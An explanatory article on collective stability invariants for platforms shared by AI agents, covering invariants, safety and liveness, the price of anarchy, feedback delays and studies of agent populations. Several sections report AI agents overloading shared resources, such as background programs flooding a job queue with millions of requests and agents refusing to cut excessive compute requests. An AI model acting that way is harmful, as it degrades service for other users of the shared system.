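# Collective stability invariants: system-wide conditions that keep locally optimised AI actions from damaging a shared platform

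## What would it mean for a platform full of AI agents to stay stable?

A collective stability invariant is a condition on a whole shared platform that is true when the platform starts and that no permitted action can make false. People choose such a condition because it keeps the platform stable, keeps its records accurate and lets participants rely on it. The platform may be a market, a network, a codebase or an online service, together with its rules and records. The agents on it are AI systems that pursue goals their users gave them. The phrase is descriptive, and no established literature goes by that name. Its ideas come from distributed computing, control theory, economics and, more recently, experiments with populations of AI agents.

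Such a condition is useful because agents that each act competently for their own objective can still produce inefficient, biased or unstable results together, as Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. Much of this problem comes from local optimisation, where an agent picks the action that scores best on its own measure and ignores the effects on everyone else. But a platform can also fail even when every agent considers the shared situation before acting.

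### Two correct checks and an overfull pool

A pool has 100 units of computing capacity, and running jobs use 60 of them. Two agents, A and B, each have a job that needs 30. A reads the meter, sees 60 units in use, and concludes that its job fits because the total would be 90. B reads the meter before A's job starts and reaches the same conclusion. Both jobs start, use rises to 120, and jobs slow down or crash, including those of other agents. Both checks were correct at the time, but A's job had started before B acted, so B's reading was out of date.

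Programmers have known about this kind of failure for decades. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) gives a simple example in which several processes share a number that starts at 0. Each process reads the number and then, in a separate step, sets it to one more than what it read. The number ends at N if N processes take turns, at 1 if they all read it before any of them writes, or at any value in between, depending only on timing.

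Explaining what went wrong in the pool requires the notion of a global state, which is everything about the platform at one moment that a system-wide condition may refer to. It includes the meter reading and whatever each agent has already read and is about to act on. A meter reading of 90 is harmless if no agent is waiting, but with the same reading the pool is one step from overload if B has already concluded that its 30 units fit.

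A permitted action is any step the platform's rules allow from one global state to the next. An invariant is a condition that is true in every state the platform can reach through permitted actions. "Use never exceeds 100" was supposed to be an invariant, but the pool's rules did not guarantee it.

How could an operator be sure? Trying out every order in which the agents might act is hopeless with more than a few of them. Lamport's alternative is the inductive invariant, a condition that passes two tests:

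1. It is true in the starting state.
2. If it is true in any state, then it is still true after any permitted step from that state.

In the faulty pool, "use is at most 100" passes the first test because use starts at 60. It fails the second in the state just described, where use is 90 and B is about to add 30. Suppose the platform instead makes the check and the claim a single step, so that nothing can happen between them. A claim then goes through only if the resulting total is at most 100, and a finished job only lowers the total. The condition then passes both tests, regardless of how many agents there are or what order they act in.

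A condition can also be a true invariant without being inductive. Suppose the platform keeps two steps but makes the first one a reservation. An agent may reserve 30 units only if use plus all outstanding reservations plus 30 comes to at most 100, and it later converts the reservation into use. Use then never exceeds 100. Yet the second test fails for "use is at most 100" alone, because the test covers every state in which the condition holds, including one with use at 90 and 30 units reserved. The platform can never reach that state, but the condition does not exclude it. The remedy is to prove the stronger condition that use plus reservations is at most 100. Reserving preserves this because of the check, and converting a reservation leaves the sum unchanged. Since reservations cannot be negative, use is also at most 100. Lamport notes that finding the stronger condition is a skill that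 takes practice.

Verifying each agent separately leaves out the effects agents have on each other, as Lamport (1977) showed in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. In his example, a producer process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer process takes them out. The producer adds a message only after seeing room, and the consumer removes one only after seeing a message. The proof must show that each process is consistent with its own assumptions, and also that no step of either process can falsify what the other is relying on. The buffer meets the second condition because the consumer's steps only ever make more room for the producer. The pool doesn't meet it, because A's claim takes room that B has counted on. Adding a second producer to Lamport's buffer would cause the same problem.

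The same point applies to much more complex agents. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that strictly puts its own progress first. The car may meet its own safety requirements and still help to jam a congested road. Sifakis also separates the actions an agent controls from those that originate in its environment, and an invariant has to hold under both. If a rack of machines fails and the pool's capacity drops from 100 to 80 while use stands at 95, the platform is overloaded even though no agent acted. If an operator leaves hardware failures off the list of possible steps, the proof that the invariant holds applies only to a pool whose hardware never fails.

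### Nothing bad happens, something good does

A pool that refuses every request will never go over its limit. This is the standing weakness of invariants, and computer scientists have a pair of terms for it. Lamport's 1977 paper divided the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "Use never exceeds 100" is a safety property. "Every request for capacity is eventually served" is a liveness property. (In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport credits the idea of invariance to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft and cheerfully admits to having stolen the words "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, an older way of modelling concurrent processes.)

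*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of executions that satisfy P.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and after that point nothing repairs it.
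- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole execution αβ is in P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing can still happen.

They then proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. So any requirement an operator has for a platform, if it can be stated about single executions, splits into a part that forbids certain behaviour and a part that demands progress. Proving the safety part requires an invariance argument like the one for the pool, while proving the liveness part requires finding a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of requests ahead of yours in a queue that nobody may jump.

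On a live platform, a safety violation can be observed at a definite moment. A request that has waited three days, however, has not yet violated the requirement that it "eventually" be served, because it still could be. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. If every request must be served within ten minutes, nothing that happens after the ten minutes can undo a missed deadline. The operator must then choose a time limit and be able to meet it.

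The amount of progress a rule allows can matter as much as whether it allows any. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied mobile robots that must avoid collisions on an n-by-n grid. Banning all motion would prevent collisions, but they reject this because the robots also have places to reach. Their first traffic law, for robots that cannot sense one another, keeps every robot moving around a single snaking loop that passes through every point of the grid. No two collide, and each reaches its destination in a number of steps that grows at most with n². The law therefore provides both safety and liveness, but a robot may have to travel around the whole grid to reach a point right next to it. A second law, for robots that can see their immediate neighbours, also prevents collisions and lets them plan routes close to the best available.

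Research on today's agents uses the same vocabulary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents built on large language models, defines a safety property as a logical formula about the sequence of actions and states that an agent's plan produces. Its main measure of success counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and its plan satisfied the property, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero. This approach does not capture the pool. A rule such as "read the meter before every claim, and claim only what fits" is a perfectly good safety property of a plan, and both agents satisfied it.

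### Staying inside a limit and settling down again

In ordinary speech, a platform is "stable" if it never breaks its limits. In control theory, a stable system is one that tends to settle again after a disturbance instead of oscillating or collapsing. A platform can have one of these properties without the other, as the same pool shows under two different sets of rules.

The first example is the repaired pool, where use cannot exceed 100. Ten agents check the meter once a minute. Each holds 9 units if the last reading was below 60 and cuts back to 3 if it was above. After a low reading, use goes to 90, then 30, and keeps alternating for as long as the agents follow this rule. Use stays within the limit every minute, but the pool never settles, and jobs start and stop all day.

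Now suppose a pool doesn't enforce its capacity limit, and every minute the agents together close half the gap between current use and a target of 80. A burst of work pushes use to 120. Use then falls to 100 after a minute, then to 90, then 85, and continues towards 80. This pool is stable, even though it exceeded its capacity limit on the way. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents share. A minute of overload in a computing pool may be a nuisance, but a minute of overdrawn accounts in a payment system can lose money permanently.

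Bad states can also be stable. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that conformity can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. A platform in such a state would return to it after a disturbance. So an operator has to specify which states the platform should settle into, as well as requiring it to settle.

An agent also generally cannot tell whether the platform is stable by examining only itself. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the quantities that determine stability may be spread across agents that share no internal state, so no agent can in general verify or enforce the condition alone. In the second pool, closing half the gap each minute works well if the ten agents do it jointly. If each agent tries to close half the gap by itself, together they overshoot by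 a wide margin, even though each is following a rule that looks reasonable.

Where agents' behaviour varies from run to run, an operator may also be unable to guarantee a strict invariant. The best the operator can promise may be that use exceeds 100 in fewer than one minute in ten thousand. Lamport's theory does not cover average properties of this kind, and checking such a promise requires statistics instead of the two tests. A collective stability invariant may be either a strict condition or a bounded statistical one.

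### Honest records and the willingness to rely on them

A platform can stay within its limits and settle after every shock, yet still be useless because its records are false or because its participants think it too risky to deal with one another.

Integrity means that records, identities and transactions are accurate and genuine, and have changed only in permitted ways. Security engineers often stress the requirement that changes be permitted. Sifakis, for instance, lists integrity among the security properties, which protect an agent and its resources against unauthorised access and interference. But the pool's meter can become wrong even when every change is permitted. Suppose that each agent, instead of adding 30 to the meter, overwrites it with the total it has worked out. A writes 90, and then B writes 90, so the meter reads 90 while the jobs are using 120 units. Both agents had permission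 to write, and no intruder touched the meter. The missing condition is that the meter always equals the sum of what the running jobs use.

Trust is participants' willingness to rely on others on the platform. Sifakis distinguishes relying on information from another agent from relying on its commitment to cooperate, and an agent may deserve one kind of reliance without the other. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the others are, so more trust is not always better.

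Integrity and trust can each exist without the other. Suppose every seller in a marketplace is who they claim to be and every ledger entry is accurate, but the entries show that a third of paid orders never arrived. Buyers rightly stay away. The overwritten meter is the opposite case. Every agent trusts the false reading of 90, and a third agent now plans a 10-unit job to fill the pool exactly. Nobody notices the error until jobs start failing. An operator who measured only how readily agents rely on the meter would find nothing wrong.

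### Related terms

The closest older idea is Shoham and Tennenholtz's "social law", a restriction on behaviour that designers agree on in advance and that each programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and they don't need a traffic controller or negotiation. The law restricts what each robot does, and the invariant it secures is that no robots collide head-on. Dividing the pool into fixed allowances would also be a social law.

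Tennenholtz (1998) also used the phrase "stable social laws", but there "stable" describes a law that agents have no incentive to break. The original theory of social laws assumed that agents obey, but when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. Robert Axelrod's "collectively stable" strategies, from the study of repeated games, likewise concern whether anyone gains by deviating.

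The closest current term is "multi-agent stability". The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, lists it as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. There it means resilience against failures that arise from interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and cascades.

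## Why do agents that each do well overload what they share?

The two agents in the pool overfilled it because one acted on an old reading. Agents can also overload a shared resource when every reading is up to date, because each agent usually bears only part of the burden its use creates. Other users bear the rest, which economists call an external cost. The standard example is a pair of roads that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920.

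Suppose two roads lead from one town to another. The long road takes an hour however many people use it. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic is on it, so it takes an hour only if everybody uses it. A driver who cares only about travel time picks the short road, because it is never slower and is faster whenever anyone else takes the long one. If every driver reasons this way, they all take the short road and every trip takes an hour. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, compares this with sending half the traffic each way, which cuts the short road's time to half an hour and the average to 3/4 of an hour without making anyone's trip longer.

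Drivers miss the best split because they ignore the delay they cause. When a share x of the traffic is already on the short road, an extra driver spends x hours there and slows everyone else on it by a total of another x hours. The driver adds 2x hours in all but notices only x. If drivers counted the whole 2x, they would stop joining the short road once 2x reached 1, which happens when half the traffic is on it, the best possible split.

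The price of anarchy is the average delay when every user takes the route that is best for themselves, divided by the lowest average delay that any routing could achieve. A value of 1 means that selfish routing adds no delay. In Pigou's example it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that it never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size if the delay on each link is a linear function of its traffic. In practice it may be lower. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for an upper bound on the price of anarchy in Singapore.

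Computing platforms can do much worse than roads because their delays are far from linear. In a standard model of a queue, the average delay is 1/(u − x), where u is the rate at which the queue can serve jobs and x is the rate at which they arrive. The delay grows without limit as x approaches u, and Roughgarden notes that the price of anarchy then has no upper limit unless traffic stays below a fixed fraction of capacity. Suppose such a queue replaces Pigou's short road, and the other route has a fixed delay equal to the queue's delay when everyone joins it. The price of anarchy is about 1.2 when total traffic is half of the queue's capacity, 1.5 at three quarters and 5.5 at 99%. An operator who keeps spare capacity therefore also limits the damage that self-interested use can do.

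Giving users another option can leave them all worse off, as Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose drivers choose between two routes, each with one leg that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes an hour and a half. If an instant connection then lets drivers combine the two legs that slow with traffic, everyone uses it. Each of those legs now takes an hour, so every trip takes two hours.

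### Flooded queues and throttled servers

These results describe users who have settled into a pattern where none of them can gain by switching. AI agents may not reach such a pattern. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. Asking more often helps an agent catch the next free slot, but everyone shares the extra load. Anthropic gives figures for only one run and doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so we can't tell how much work the extra requests displaced.

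Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the loss more directly. Five agents producing images, text, video, code and speech shared one server with 20 TFLOPS of computing power per round (one TFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second). Each agent could request between 2 and 8 TFLOPS, and more computing power always improved its output. If the requests totalled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)². Each agent therefore gets 4 if all five ask for 4, but only 8 × (20/40)² = 2 if all five ask for 8.

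Under the throttling rule, the group gets less computing power when it requests too much, but an individual agent still gains by asking for more. Suppose four agents each ask for 4 units and the fifth asks for 8. The total is 24, so the fifth agent receives about 5.6 and the others drop to about 2.8 each. Within the permitted range, an agent always gets more computing power by requesting more, whatever the others request. Agents that optimise only their own output will therefore all ask for 8, and the server will deliver 10 units instead of 20.

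After each round, the agents received reports on allocations and on how far the server had cut them. They still requested too much in total, and some consistently refused to lower their requests. The incentive helps explain this, because no information about the others changes an agent's best request. In different versions of the prompt, the researchers told agents to put their own quality first, told them to put avoiding throttling first, or gave them both goals without ranking them. The last two versions led to less waste than the first, but neither eliminated throttling. Agents that want to keep the total under 20 still have to work out which of them should ask for less, and these agents had no way to agree on this. Each version ran for five rounds with three repetitions, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. Huang and colleagues suggest that such systems may need coordination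 mechanisms or hard limits as well as prompts.

Overuse can also shrink the resource itself. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents each managed an electricity user with a surplus by day and a need for power at night, and all four drew on a common reserve. Each agent aimed to maintain its own supply, and none was instructed to protect the reserve. They drew it below a level that the same environment could have sustained, which reduced their later supply, so they failed at their own goal too.

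### Are more capable agents worse at sharing?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that making agents more sophisticated helps or harms collective outcomes depending on how scarce the shared resource is. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for C of them, where C ranged from 1 to 6. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when at most C agents did, or held back when more than C did. Otherwise it lost a point.

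Each agent contained a small language model with 124 million to 410 million parameters. The model received the recent numbers of users as a string of digits and produced probabilities for the next digit. Code outside the agent added up the probabilities of the digits 0 to C to get the forecast chance that the resource would not overflow. The agent then acted on this forecast or against it, to a degree set by a single number called its disposition.

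Johnson compared five populations. The simplest consisted of identical agents that flipped independent weighted coins. The others added learning (adjusting the disposition), a mixture of models, both, or both plus a tendency to form groups. When the capacity C was less than about half the number of agents, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least often and the identical learners most often. When C was well above half, the mixed populations that learned almost never overloaded it. The ranking also reversed near one half with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, and varied models that learn for seven cars sharing five stations.

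That advice depends heavily on how Johnson built the coin-flippers. Each uses the resource with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents, so their average demand equals capacity. The agents in the other populations are not given C or N. Capacity affects them only through the outside code that converts their forecasts, and nothing makes their average demand match it. So under scarcity, the experiment compares agents that start with the right rate of use against agents that have to find it, as much as it compares simple agents with sophisticated ones. For the two charging stations, simple software will work well only if someone has programmed it to charge with probability 2/7.

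The coin-flippers aren't especially good either. By the binomial formula, they overload the resource in 26% to 36% of rounds at every capacity from 1 to 6. The reversal must therefore come from the other populations, and the number of agents that typically try at once seems to explain much of it. Johnson reports that in the group-forming population, only about three or four of the seven agents use the resource even when there is room for more. That many agents will overload a resource with room for two but fit easily into one with room for five. So overload is low at high capacity partly because some places stay empty, which the overload rate doesn't count.

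Individual agents' scores also need careful interpretation. When the resource had room for only one agent, some agents in the group-forming population won 84% of rounds, even though 91.5% of all rounds were overloaded. An agent can win an overloaded round only by staying away, so most of those wins came from not using the resource.

The models are also tiny. Johnson defends this as realistic for devices that run without a reliable internet connection, but predicting the next digit is very different from how a current agent would reason about a shared server. In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used larger commercial models and filled the gap in what agents knew by telling groups of three or four both the capacity and the number of players. The scoring was the same. With four agents and room for two, large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and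 Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8%. Agents that each used the resource at random with probability C/N, here one half, would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. An agent that uses the resource wins if at most one other agent uses it, while an agent that holds back wins only if all three others use it. Against three agents that choose by coin flip, using the resource wins half the time and holding back wins one time in eight, so a self-interested agent uses it more than half the time. If all four agents act independently and use the resource with the same probability, the two choices become equally good when that probability is about 0.65, and overload then occurs in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this figure, and only the large models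 did clearly worse than independent self-interest would predict.

It is hard to say whether their size was the reason. The runs also differed in the personality descriptions in the prompts and in how the researchers added randomness, and the comparison has no error estimates. In groups of three large-model agents with room for one, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Changing only the personality description, a sentence or two of the prompt, moved the overload rate by as much as 64 points, so an uneven mix of personalities could easily produce the 19-point gap between large and small models. The evidence supports the claim that agents can know the limit and still exceed it, and that greater capability does not reliably prevent this. That claim is narrower than the one in Johnson's title.

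### Agents that make the same choice

Mori and Johnson think that similar models reason alike and so act together. Suppose each of N agents uses a resource with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. The variance of total demand is then

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 100 agents each use a shared resource half the time and choose independently, the number using it in a given round has a standard deviation of 5. A correlation of only 0.1 between their choices raises the standard deviation to 16.5. If the resource has room for 60 agents, this correlation increases overload from about 2 rounds in 100 to roughly 1 in 4, although no agent uses the resource more often than before.

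Their own data suggest a simpler cause in the worst cases. The optimists overloaded the resource because each of them asked for it about 90% of the time, even though their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. So agents can be alike in how much they ask for or in when they ask, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

Anthropic found the same uniformity in choices that had nothing to do with capacity. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another, researchers asked a group of agents to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of project. Those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could communicate. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in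 which each player gains by defecting but all lose if everyone defects. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their own rewards. Trading agents with similar rules might likewise all sell at once.

These agents had nearly identical contexts. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

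Agents struggle to escape collisions like these by reasoning more. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to divide a set of targets among themselves, acting at the same time and without messages. They all picked the most obvious target, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. Labelling one agent "Leader" and another "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't specify who should take which target. Predicting the other agent's choice didn't help either, because an agent that predicts its own copy repeats its own reasoning. The agents needed to differ in some way that affected which target each one chose.

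Johnson's results suggest that mixing models isn't a general cure for overload, because under scarcity the mixed populations did worse than identical coin-flippers. Telling agents to do the opposite of the crowd also failed. In Mori and Johnson's groups of three, contrarian agents overloaded the resource in 70% of rounds, apparently because several of them saw that it had been crowded, expected it to be free next and used it at the same time. On the shared server, the five agents already had different jobs, but each still gained by asking for more. Variety can keep agents from making the same choice at once, but it doesn't remove the incentive to over-ask or match total demand to capacity.

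### Capacity that nobody uses

Uniform behaviour can also leave a resource idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to finish before a deadline, using either of two simulated servers. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could take six jobs per round. Server B could take two per round throughout. The status report ran two rounds late, so it still listed A as unavailable after the recovery.

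Some capacity went unused because no agent tried A. In one test, A had just recovered but no agent had yet succeeded there. Two models, given either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, chose A in none of 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word explanation that A might recover changed this, but the size of the effect depended on the layout of the report. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A 99% of the time with an expanded layout and 1% of the time with a compact one.

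A further test produced a more revealing failure, this time after a success. Nine agents had one decision left and saw a correct record that server A had just served a job. Servers A and B could together complete eight of the nine jobs. Four of the five models sent almost every valid request to A, which completed six jobs while B stood idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

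With eight others heading for A, an agent has a two-in-three chance of service there and would be certain of service at B. Going to A is therefore a mistake even for a selfish agent, which makes this loss different from the one Pigou described. Self-interested agents who knew the capacities and the number of competitors would together complete about 7.3 jobs on average if they chose at random with the right probabilities. The agents did not know that nine of them remained, but telling them didn't fix the problem in either of the two models the researchers tested, and Haiku still chose A every time.

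Giving the agents different inputs worked better, at least for some models. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. They used the same set of numbers in two ways, giving all nine members of a group the same number or each member a different one. The average number of completed jobs, out of a possible eight, was as follows:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
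|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

In Sol and Gemini, the overall share of requests that went to A was nearly the same whether group members had matching or different numbers. The gain came from spreading the choices within each group, so checking each agent's decisions in isolation would have missed it. Haiku needed an explicit rule telling each agent which server to use for which numbers, and then averaged 7.46. It fell short of eight because random numbers don't always produce the right count for each server.

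Uniform choices do no harm when there is room for them. If n jobs are waiting, the servers have room for a and b jobs per round, and h rounds remain, then sending everything to A wastes

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}

jobs. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round left, the waste is 8 − 6 = 2. With only six jobs waiting, or with a second round to try again, it is zero, and both models that the researchers tested under those conditions lost nothing.

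However, extra rounds don't remove the delays caused by agents moving together. In a separate test with no breakdown, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 went to A first. The ten it rejected all switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting then all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When agents couldn't see the request counts, most of those rejected tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

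## When do agents' reactions feed on one another?

The 16 agents that swung together between two servers were all reacting to request counts from the previous round. When readings arrive late, agents can keep correcting a problem they have already fixed, and the extra corrections create a new problem.

Suppose an operator wants a computing pool to run at 60 units, and an agent corrects any deviation once a minute. Call the deviation x(t). The agent removes k·x units, where k is its feedback gain, the size of its response as a multiple of the deviation. With an up-to-date reading, x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t), and the pool settles for any k between 0 and 2. If the reading is a minute old, the rule becomes

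x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1),

and the pool settles only if k is between 0 and 1.

One agent with a gain of 0.6 is therefore safe. Two such agents, each correcting the whole deviation as if it were alone, have a combined gain of 1.2. If use has stood at 70 for two minutes when they start, it then develops like this:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
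| One agent | 70 | 64 | 58 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 60.9 |
| Two agents | 70 | 58 | 46 | 48.4 | 65.2 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 49.9 | 34.5 |

By minute 1, the two agents have brought use slightly below the target. But both still see 70, so together they remove another 12 units. With current readings, they would have taken use from 70 to 58 to 60.4, and the pool would have settled almost at once.

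Solutions of the form x(t) = λᵗ require λ² − λ + k = 0. When k is above 1/4, the two values of λ are complex numbers of size √k, so use swings around the target and the swings change in size by a factor of √k each minute. The limit is 1 because the swings grow when k is above 1. The factor is about 0.77 for one agent and 1.10 for two.

The condition that the gains add up to less than 1 applies to the whole platform, and neither agent can check it without knowing the other's gain.

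Longer delays make the condition stricter. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* gives the exact limit, which goes back to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976). When readings are d steps old, the combined gain must lie between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). The upper limit is 0.62 for a delay of two steps, 0.45 for three and 0.15 for ten. Agents with a combined gain of 0.5 are stable when the meter is two minutes late and unstable when it is three minutes late, so an operator can destabilise a pool just by slowing its meter.

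Swings in a real system can't grow forever, because use can't fall below zero or exceed the machines' physical capacity. A system that overcorrects may instead repeat the same swing indefinitely, which engineers call a limit cycle.

### Two controllers in one 5G cell

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) looked for this kind of instability in a mobile network that follows O-RAN, an open architecture. O-RAN lets an operator run control programs from several vendors side by side, but gives those programs no way to learn one another's goals.

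The experiment used a single cell with 51 resource blocks, the units of radio capacity that a base station allocates in each time slot. Two "slices" shared the blocks, one for traffic that needs short delays and one for traffic that needs high throughput. Each slice had a quota of blocks, and if the quotas added up to more than a cap on the total, the base station scaled both down.

One agent protected latency by adding two blocks to the first slice's quota when delays exceeded 18 milliseconds. It also added two blocks to the second slice's quota when throughput fell below 8 megabits per second. The other agent saved energy by lowering the cap two blocks at a time when traffic used less than 72% of it, and raised it again when traffic used more than 92%. Both acted every five seconds. The researchers estimated the delay around the whole loop at about seven seconds.

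The two goals conflict because extra blocks for the first slice leave more capacity idle, which counts as waste under the energy agent's rule. The energy agent then lowers the cap, the base station scales the quotas down, delays rise, and the latency agent requests more blocks.

Natanzi and Tang's first proposition gives conditions under which this should never settle. For each cap there is a smallest quota that meets the delay target, and for each quota there is a largest cap that keeps utilisation at 72%. The product of the slopes of these two relationships, ignoring its sign, is the gain g of the loop. Suppose g is above 1 near the point that would satisfy both agents, and readings are at least one control period late. The proposition then states that the cell can't stay at that point and enters a limit cycle with swings of at least

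δ·⌈τ/T⌉

blocks, where δ is the step size, τ the loop delay and T the time between actions, with the fraction rounded up. The reason is that an agent keeps stepping in the same direction until its first step shows up in the readings. In this experiment the formula gives 2 × 2 = 4 blocks.

The published proof is only a sketch, and one step in it is doubtful. The researchers argue that the cell must eventually repeat itself because it has a finite number of possible settings, and that it can't come to rest because the balance point is unstable. But it could come to rest somewhere else, such as at the lowest permitted cap. This is a real possibility because a higher quota leads to a lower cap and a lower cap leads to a higher quota, which by itself pushes the two settings steadily apart instead of back and forth.

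Their remedy is an arbiter called AURA, a component that admits or refuses each change the agents propose. A proposal must pass three tests:

1. It must be feasible. The quotas may not add up to more than the cap, the cap may not exceed 51 blocks, and the first slice's quota may not fall below a floor.
2. It must respect the dwell time, which is the minimum wait before anyone may change a shared variable again. Here the wait was eight seconds, just over the estimated loop delay.
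3. It must change something by at least one block.

If proposals conflict, the arbiter puts the delay target first, throughput second and energy saving last. It needs only the change an agent proposes, so it can treat the agent's reasoning as a black box.

According to the second proposition, the cell then stops changing after a finite number of admitted actions, at a setting that passes the feasibility test. The dwell time ensures that agents see the effect of the last change to a variable before anyone changes it again. Each admitted change is then supposed to improve the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one, and with finitely many settings such improvements can't continue forever. The proof, also a sketch, assumes that the feasibility test would block any change that harms a more important goal, but the test covers only quotas and the cap. A cut in the first slice's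 quota could lengthen delays and still pass if the quota stayed above its floor.

Natanzi and Tang compared four arrangements, with five six-minute runs of each. Every run included two surges in traffic. The table gives averages, with swings measured after the first 40 seconds:

| | Fixed quotas | Latency agent alone | Both agents | Both agents with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in the cap (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
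| Swing in the first slice's quota (blocks) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Second slice below its throughput target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| First slice above its delay target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

The arbiter clearly stabilised the cell and protected the second slice, but it is less clear that the agents' interaction had caused these problems. The latency agent cannot change the cap, so the cap could not move when that agent ran alone. The researchers never ran the energy agent alone, and it might have moved the cap by itself as traffic rose and fell. One agent was also enough to starve the second slice, which did worst when only the latency agent was running.

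The results also don't show a limit cycle of the predicted size. During and after the second surge, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted 4. Natanzi and Tang did not measure g or vary the delay or the step size, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the movement came from late readings.

The arbiter's refusals help explain the stability. It rejected 548 proposals, 537 for infeasibility, 11 because of the dwell time and none for being too small. Most refusals stopped the energy agent from lowering the cap below what the quotas already required. The runs tended to settle with quotas of about 26 and 18 blocks and a cap of 44, which leaves no spare blocks. At that point the latency agent can't raise a quota without exceeding the cap, and the energy agent can't lower the cap without going below the quotas, so the cell is stable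 largely because the agents block each other.

This may have contributed to the arbiter's main drawback, which is that the first slice missed its delay target in 92.9% of measurements, more often than under any other arrangement. The miss rate was high under all four arrangements because delays in the simulated radio often exceeded 18 milliseconds whatever the agents did. When the researchers fixed the quotas and cap at the arbiter's usual resting point and removed the agents, the slice still missed its target in 87.0% of measurements. They could not explain the remaining gap of about six points, and with five runs some of it may be chance. They suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a larger cap as a single change, which would offer a way out of the deadlock.

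The agents in this study followed fixed rules, and the radio was simulated on a single server. Natanzi and Tang chose simple agents so they could trace any instability to the agents' interactions. They have not yet tested the arbiter with agents that learn or use language models.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Some systems recover from a small disturbance but stay in a bad state after a larger one, even when conditions have returned to normal. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives engineers a framework for these failures, based on years of running large systems.

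The standard example is the retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates one with a server that can handle 35 requests per step. Clients send it 30 new requests per step and resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The server catches up after a mild surge in demand, but after a worse one the backlog keeps growing even though new demand is back at 30 requests per step.

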